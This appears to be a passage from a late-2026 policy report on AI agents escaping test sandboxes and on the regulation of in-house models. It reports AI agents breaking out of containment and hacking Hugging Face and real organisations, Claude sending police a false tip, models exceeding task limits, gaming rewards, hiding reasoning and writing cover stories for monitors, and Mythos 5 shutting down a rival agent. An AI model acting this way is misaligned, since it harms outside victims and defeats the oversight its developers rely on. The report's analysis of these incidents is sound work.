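| 26 May | Reached the internet from a training run | At about this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a service on the research network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the service offline and started on repairs |
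| 7–8 July | Got out again through a different flaw | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Broke into Hugging Face, until 13 July | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an attack run entirely by AI agents but said it didn't know which model was behind them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, including the FBI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared their investigations and found the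 same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

Kokotajlo feared that a secretive company would have too few people looking for faults. People at OpenAI saw this fault about six weeks before the agents got out again in July, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant. More researchers would have helped only if one of them could have reached someone with the power to stop the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company makes its money from openly shared models, but Hugging Face, an outsider, did notice the break-in first because it was the victim.

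Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack, because commercial models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The attacking agents had no such filters. Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders.

### What the agents reached, and what OpenAI changed

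The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face's users run. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the logs and machines that investigators examined. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

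The damage inside OpenAI could have been more serious for a company that uses AI models to build their successors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud and obtained credentials for several internal systems. The agents were trying to pass a test, but the same access could have helped an agent trying to alter the next model's training.

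OpenAI shut the prototype down, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It now runs high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation and is building tools that let staff halt a whole class of tests at once. It has also centralized incident response and is expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning.

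OpenAI's commercial products already had some of the safeguards that were missing from its in-house testing. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and tools of those products. A second model that reviews risky actions in the products would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI designed these experiments after it knew what to look for, so the results may make the safeguards look more effective than they are. But they suggest that paying customers had a safer version of the technology than the company's own researchers did.

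### Restricting readers does nothing to stop an agent

OpenAI had already limited the prototype to a small number of its employees, as a worried company might propose, and nobody at Hugging Face had ever received an answer from it. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their unreleased models are too powerful to release safely, but this one caused harm without being released.

People writing in 1998 expected an AI to escape by persuading the people who talked to it. These agents didn't persuade anyone, so the risk depended on which computers they could reach, not on how many people read their outputs. Yudkowsky and Brown were right that the software around an AI would have flaws, and Atkins was right to want a machine with no internet connection. OpenAI's sandbox had an indirect connection because agents needed to install software packages to do their work. Removing it would have made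 the tests less useful, as containment usually does.

The government review that Trump ordered on 2 June wouldn't have caught the prototype either, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

### Similar accidents at Anthropic and a government institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out. In one run, Claude published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

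The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the date as 2026. A newer research model stopped when it realised that it had broken into a real system.

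In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic complains that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained these incidents, and that it later walked the statement back. The open connection explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real.

Anthropic later disclosed more cases, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic didn't find out for two months. In another case, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model took data from a state agency's database without paying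 the fee. A restriction to engineers would still allow that researcher to use the model. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, but that wouldn't prevent a case like the researcher's, which happened outside an evaluation.

Government inspectors have also had an accident. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that agents it was testing had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. A government that only wants to inspect a model can therefore endanger outsiders too, even if it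 never copies the weights.

### How often models go out of bounds

Anthropic tried to measure this tendency by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

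Such a test can show that one model gives in to temptation more often than another. The fall from 39% is large enough to suggest that Anthropic changed something important between Mythos 5 and its successor. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means very little, since it would be two cases in 1,000 scenarios.

The test can't show how often a model would escape a properly secured sandbox, because Anthropic deliberately weakened this one. Even if the rate per scenario is low, an incident can be likely at a company that runs many agents. If each run independently had a 3.1% chance of going out of bounds, 22 runs would have an even chance of including at least one such case. With 1,200 agents, the number that used OpenAI's message board, the company would expect about 37 cases.

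Test results are harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

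Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does. All its violations would then come from the other 10%, so an overall violation rate of 3.1% would mean that it breaks the rules 31% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, which is nearly as bad as Mythos 5's result. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the 3.1% figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

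Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real internet because it had concluded that its surroundings weren't real. Some of the violations in Anthropic's sandbox may have the same cause, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. Researchers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but a model may suspect a test without saying so there. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself has written that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

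AISI's tests of OpenAI's models suggest the opposite. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but exceeded them anyway. It exceeded them much less often when the testers told it that anything they hadn't listed was off limits. Yet in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. A newer model can therefore behave better in ordinary work and still be more likely to attack outside targets when a task seems to call for it.

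### METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the report rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. It covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. In one of the report's experiments, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

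METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

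METR's reason for agreeing will stop applying as models improve. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network built to be hard to attack in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models are also OpenAI's, while METR was judging Anthropic's. But hacking is one of the abilities a misaligned model would need, and it improved this much within five months of the breach.

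As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on alignment and monitoring, the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found weakest. Monitoring is also becoming harder. AISI found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and more often evade a monitor that sees only their actions.

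## Anthropic's waiting period for new models

Many people inside Anthropic and OpenAI shared METR's doubts about alignment and monitoring. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* repeats the sources' account that the models had become difficult or at times impossible to control in tests. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, was part of the problem because more capable models got better at cheating for the reward. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) reports that the most advanced models also hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

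Some staff thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under consideration that would give customers limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt its own interests.

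Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a sign of what such models can do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. But Axios's sources said the companies' unreleased models had also made leaps in hacking and AI research, whose results are much harder to check than a proof.

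### The engineers who build the next model

The Hugging Face breach had already shown that an in-house model can harm outsiders by accident. Self-improvement is a further reason to agree with Anthropic's spokesperson. Restricting a model to internal use would remove most of the danger that a stranger will ask it for a weapon design, but the model could still shape a more capable successor, because the engineers building that successor would still see and use its outputs. The restriction might even speed up their work, since the company could use the computing power for research instead of for customers.

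METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration.

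Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If progress is 90% faster and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 72% faster. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, though only months earlier their group had judged the world to be moving more slowly than the scenario.

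The public had never used the models behind the acceleration. Staff with access to the most capable one said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. These self-reports are much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, and productivity at one's own tasks isn't the same as progress in the models. But both measures rose while the company was withholding the models from customers, so withholding them evidently didn't stop the loop.

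Anthropic's policy treats its threshold for automated research as crossed at a doubling, and the benchmark figure is close to that. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it, judging from METR's public report and the policy's wording.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according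 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Alexander's Dr. Good kept his methods secret for the same reason.

### What Amodei announced

In September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he explained what Anthropic would do by itself and what he wanted Congress to require (Amodei, 2026). He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

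Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will use a new model for safety, security and alignment work during the wait if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

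Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on every company at or near the frontier. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. The wait is meant to keep people involved in building each generation of models while allowing companies to use AI for ordinary research tasks.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

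During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. The most sensitive models must now run on groups of computers that few employees can access, so Anthropic has begun to restrict its own engineers' access too.

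The exemption for safety work is understandable, because a model very good at finding flaws can help repair the systems that contain it. But the exemption also allows some of the uses that would matter most if the model were misaligned. Charnock and colleagues warned that a misaligned model might manipulate the research meant to establish whether its successors are safe. Under the exemption, only Anthropic's initial check protects that research.

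annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had proposed a stricter rule on 11 November. A company could test a new model for safety but couldn't use it internally for anything else until the wait was over. In an emergency, an outside auditor could allow one named version to be used early to respond to a specific incident. This would keep an unfamiliar model away from safety research as well as capability research, at the cost of giving up its help for a few weeks.

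### How much time a wait gains

Suppose a company needs a fixed number of days to build each generation, and the full waiting period adds to that time. The number of generations per year is then 365 divided by the sum of the build time and the waiting period, in days.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
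| 45 | 8.1 a year | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With a 30-day cycle, the company builds about 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait cuts that to 8, and a 60-day wait cuts it to 4. With a 180-day cycle, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. Anthropic's cycle may be closer to 30 days than to 180, since three unreleased models that METR studied finished training in July, August–September and September–October. But these dates don't show how much each model contributed to the next.

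The wait has a larger effect as AI shortens the cycle. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to six. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last, so a company could build fewer models with larger improvements between them.

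The calculation exaggerates the delay because the engineers continue their research during the wait with the last model they were allowed to use. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the engineers do in 14 days with the old model what they could have done in 11.7 with the new one, so the company loses only 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses seven days. The loss approaches the full 14 days only if the old model is nearly useless by comparison.

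In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the total delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived. By this estimate, a 60-day legal wait would gain about a third of a year.

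Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's modelling to estimate that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five. These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

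Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling gave a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, an estimate he thought was slightly too low. The company's research other than pretraining continued. The delay may still be worthwhile because, as Anthropic said, a thief who copied the weights could escape every later waiting period.

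Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He supposed that people would lose control after six more generations and that all progress would stop during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days, which he considered a pitiful offer from a company that might be on its way to causing human extinction. The assumption that all progress stops favours Anthropic, so the actual gain may be smaller.

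The waiting period also gives people time to study a model before it helps build another. Fourteen days is a considerable improvement on the 24 hours Anthropic spent checking Mythos Preview, but whether it is long enough depends on the fault being looked for. A test for a dangerous skill may take an afternoon, but annawang points out that some problems appear only when models have memory, work on long tasks or act in large groups. annawang proposes that the wait grow from 10 days to as many as 90.

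A company could also avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps, none of which counts as advancing the frontier. Under annawang's proposal, small improvements would add up, because a new version would have to wait once it was substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Someone would still have to decide what "substantially" means.

### OpenAI's pause and Pachocki's limits

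OpenAI had stopped for longer than 14 days, or at least more completely. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives a different reason for the pause, saying that OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks because Astra had turned out to be extremely good at hacking.

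During such a pause, the company can't continue with the previous model, because most of the work has stopped. The pause happens only if something alarms the company, whereas Anthropic's wait applies to each new frontier model even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

Neither kind of delay guarantees that the company will know more at the end. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra's testers found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

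OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on understanding instead of time. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, called for "common limits" that companies would pass only once they understood well enough how their models behave, Freedom Bunker reports. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared. They wanted to limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before it crossed each threshold.

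According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI also published perplexity figures for its base models (those that have only been through pretraining) and suggested that this measure could help in pacing AI. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower score means better predictions. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

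A limit based on perplexity would give companies a number they could compare if they used the same test text. But reinforcement learning, one of the main causes of recent progress, comes after pretraining. Two models built on the same base could have very different abilities, so a limit based only on perplexity could miss much of the improvement. Perplexity measures a model's capability, but Pachocki's condition for going further is that people understand the model, which is much harder to measure.

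A threshold is better in principle, since no company should proceed merely because 14 days have passed. But a wait is much easier to enforce, because an auditor can count days without settling whether anyone understands the model. Under annawang's scheme, the count would begin when the company filed a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. A law could combine the two by requiring a minimum wait and letting an agency extend it when tests leave serious doubts, which is close to what Amodei proposed.

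### Letting officials block a model inside the company

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model before it is released. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, officials could forbid its release or stop the company from training or using it.

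This would let a state decide whether even the engineers who built a model may use it. In June the government had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 without publishing its reasons. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His proposal would give officials broader power over internal models but restrict how they use it. Anthropic would benefit from that restriction, given its experience in June.

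Lifland supports the blocking power despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. He doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon dispute makes this a practical worry. A government that wanted unrestricted use of a model could threaten to block the company's next training run until the company agreed. Requiring published reasons and allowing a quick appeal to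 a court would make that harder, as would giving the decision to an agency that doesn't use the models.

During the waiting period, a company can't use a new model to improve future ones, but an army that asked for the model could use it to plan cyberattacks from the first day. A company worried about misalignment would need a separate rule to prevent government use.

### Who would follow the rule

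Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the 14-day wait. The company decides which models advance the frontier, when training has finished and what counts as safety work. It has previously dropped another commitment, its pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that outsiders never saw the original pretraining date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors about the pretraining delay in October, weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, this disclosure makes it more credible that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The disclosure doesn't show that the delay was long enough.

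Amodei agrees that voluntary rules are insufficient and says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He therefore wants Congress to impose a longer wait, and he wants independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators need to see the research to tell whether it improves safety or capability.

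Rivals may also refuse to wait. Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if all the companies want a slowdown, they can still keep going if each fears losing customers and researchers.

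Amodei replies that good practices spread. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the policy. OpenAI provided some evidence for this when it followed Anthropic in agreeing to admit evaluators. But a waiting period slows a company's research more than admitting evaluators does, and the slowdown grows as AI becomes more useful for research. Häggström thinks that shouldn't matter, because a company that may be about to destroy the world ought to delay whether or not anyone joins it.

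A law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets, so they would have less to follow if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

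Lifland's estimates suggest that the difference between the voluntary and legal waits matters. A delay of about four weeks would use up roughly a seventh of an American lead of six and a half months. A delay of three and a half to five months would use up more than half of it, unless Chinese progress slows too. Lifland thinks people need many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and seek an agreement with China.

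Some critics object that the rules would entrench the leading firms. Le Pogam argued that companies like Anthropic can afford many lawyers and would write rules that keep newcomers out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace its chief executive wanted to set, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself.

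The waiting period is a poor tool for keeping out small companies. It would apply to developers at or near the frontier, so a company like Argil, which makes video products, wouldn't have to wait unless it built a model at that level. The leader would also lose research time during the wait while others catch up. Amodei also opposes two policies an established company might be expected to want: a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules.

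The critics have a stronger case about the testing, audits and assessments that would come with the wait. A new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for all of them without Anthropic's revenue. Congress could reduce that burden by paying for the tests, and it could write the rules without letting Anthropic choose them. Some members want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The leading companies would lose the most under such a ban.

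## Laws and proposals for inspecting models used only inside a company

Amodei wants officials to be able to block a model inside a company. To do that, they have to know that the model exists and what it can do. But an agency that learns what a model can do may decide to use it. Whether a government can inspect a model without also being able to use it depends on what its inspectors are allowed to see, where they work and who employs them.

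### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a detailed plan for in-house models in April 2025. In it, Stix and colleagues pointed out that governments already supervise other dangerous products before anyone can buy them. An American manufacturer can't begin testing an unregistered pesticide without a permit, and the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse one if the safety data are inadequate.

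Under the plan, a team of employees would test each new model before the rest of the company could use it. The tests would include checks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The team would report to an oversight board, which would decide whether the company could use the model. If the board approved, it would write rules on who could use the model and for what. A security researcher with a clearance might get full access, for example, and a salesperson none. Fewer people would have access to more capable models.

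The company could fill the board with independent experts. Once models become a national security concern, officials from selected agencies could replace them and require the company's staff to get security clearances. If the experts stayed, an agency might still be able to "vet and veto" some decisions.

Employees with access would read a description of the model's abilities and the rules for using it. The government agency would get both documents, along with results of tests for dangerous abilities, details of the safeguards, and emergency plans. The public would get only an outline, including which test results trigger safeguards and who sits on the board. Stix and colleagues feared that publishing more would speed up the race between companies.

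The agency would therefore receive documents, not the model. Reading that a model can break into a power company wouldn't enable an official to do it. But the agency would have to rely on the company to test thoroughly and report honestly.

In return, the state could help guard the company's data centres, give it priority during attacks, supply power in an emergency and speed up its permits. This bargain makes the plan riskier, because a company that depends on the state for electricity and protection would find it hard to let officials read about its best model but refuse to let them use it. AI companies had already proposed partnerships of their own, including training models on classified data to make custom versions for national security.

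Officials on the board would also help decide which engineers could work with the model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety once everyone on the project needs a security clearance.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

Unlike Apollo's voluntary plan, the EU's AI Act is binding, but its text is unclear on whether it covers models used only inside a company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, who also worked on Apollo's plan, gives the arguments for and against coverage.

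The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models like Claude, a company's duties begin only when it places the model on the market. But according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at its start), a company's own model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, data and computing power to do AI research, so the company will nearly always have built it into a system.

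Under the same recital, a company's duties don't apply to a model it uses for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company could try to claim either exemption for a self-improving AI.

Pistillo thinks the research exemption is narrow, because the Act treats scientific research differently from research aimed at a product. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, and defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a researcher who trains a deceptive model to study deception, but not a company that uses a model to improve its training methods. This reading is persuasive when applied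 to Anthropic or OpenAI, because both sell the models their research produces.

Location may be a bigger loophole. The Act can apply to an American company if its staff in the EU use the system or its output. A company that kept both the model and its output inside its American offices might avoid the Act. The Act would cover a successor that the company later sold in the EU, but by then the original model would have finished helping to build it.

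When the Act does apply, the Commission's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents. It should also get a detailed report on each model a company places on the market, including how the company has used the model to develop others. Kwon and Casper found that for internal systems, the main document is only a general safety framework. Companies also decide for themselves whether a change to a model is large enough to require a new assessment.

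Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand further documents and run its own tests on a general-purpose model, and it has to keep what it learns confidential. It has no army or spy agency, so it has less reason than the US government to want a hacking model for its own operations. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission can't use it to check what a European army does with a model.

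### Three American states

California's *SB 53*, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, directly addresses companies' internal use of their models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

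These summaries are confidential. Lawmakers removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The public gets a report on each new model before the company makes it available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The company doesn't have to publish this report for a model that stays in-house.

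New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Kwon and Casper, who compared the rules as they stood in January 2026, found that it requires similar quarterly summaries. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the state, so officials can see which companies to watch but not what models those companies have. Some duties in both laws depend on "extensive" internal use, which neither law defines, so a company could argue that a model run day and night by 20 researchers doesn't count.

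Quarterly reports are also slow for this purpose. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in-house for six weeks before announcing it. If a company reports every 13 weeks and its models finish training at random times, there is a 54% chance that no summary falls due during such a six-week period. In that case, the state would receive its first summary covering the model after the public announcement.

A bigger weakness is that officials in California and New York receive the company's conclusions but not the data behind them, and neither law provides for an independent check. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), will require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.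 Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and will assess the company's compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it.

The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The agency also receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

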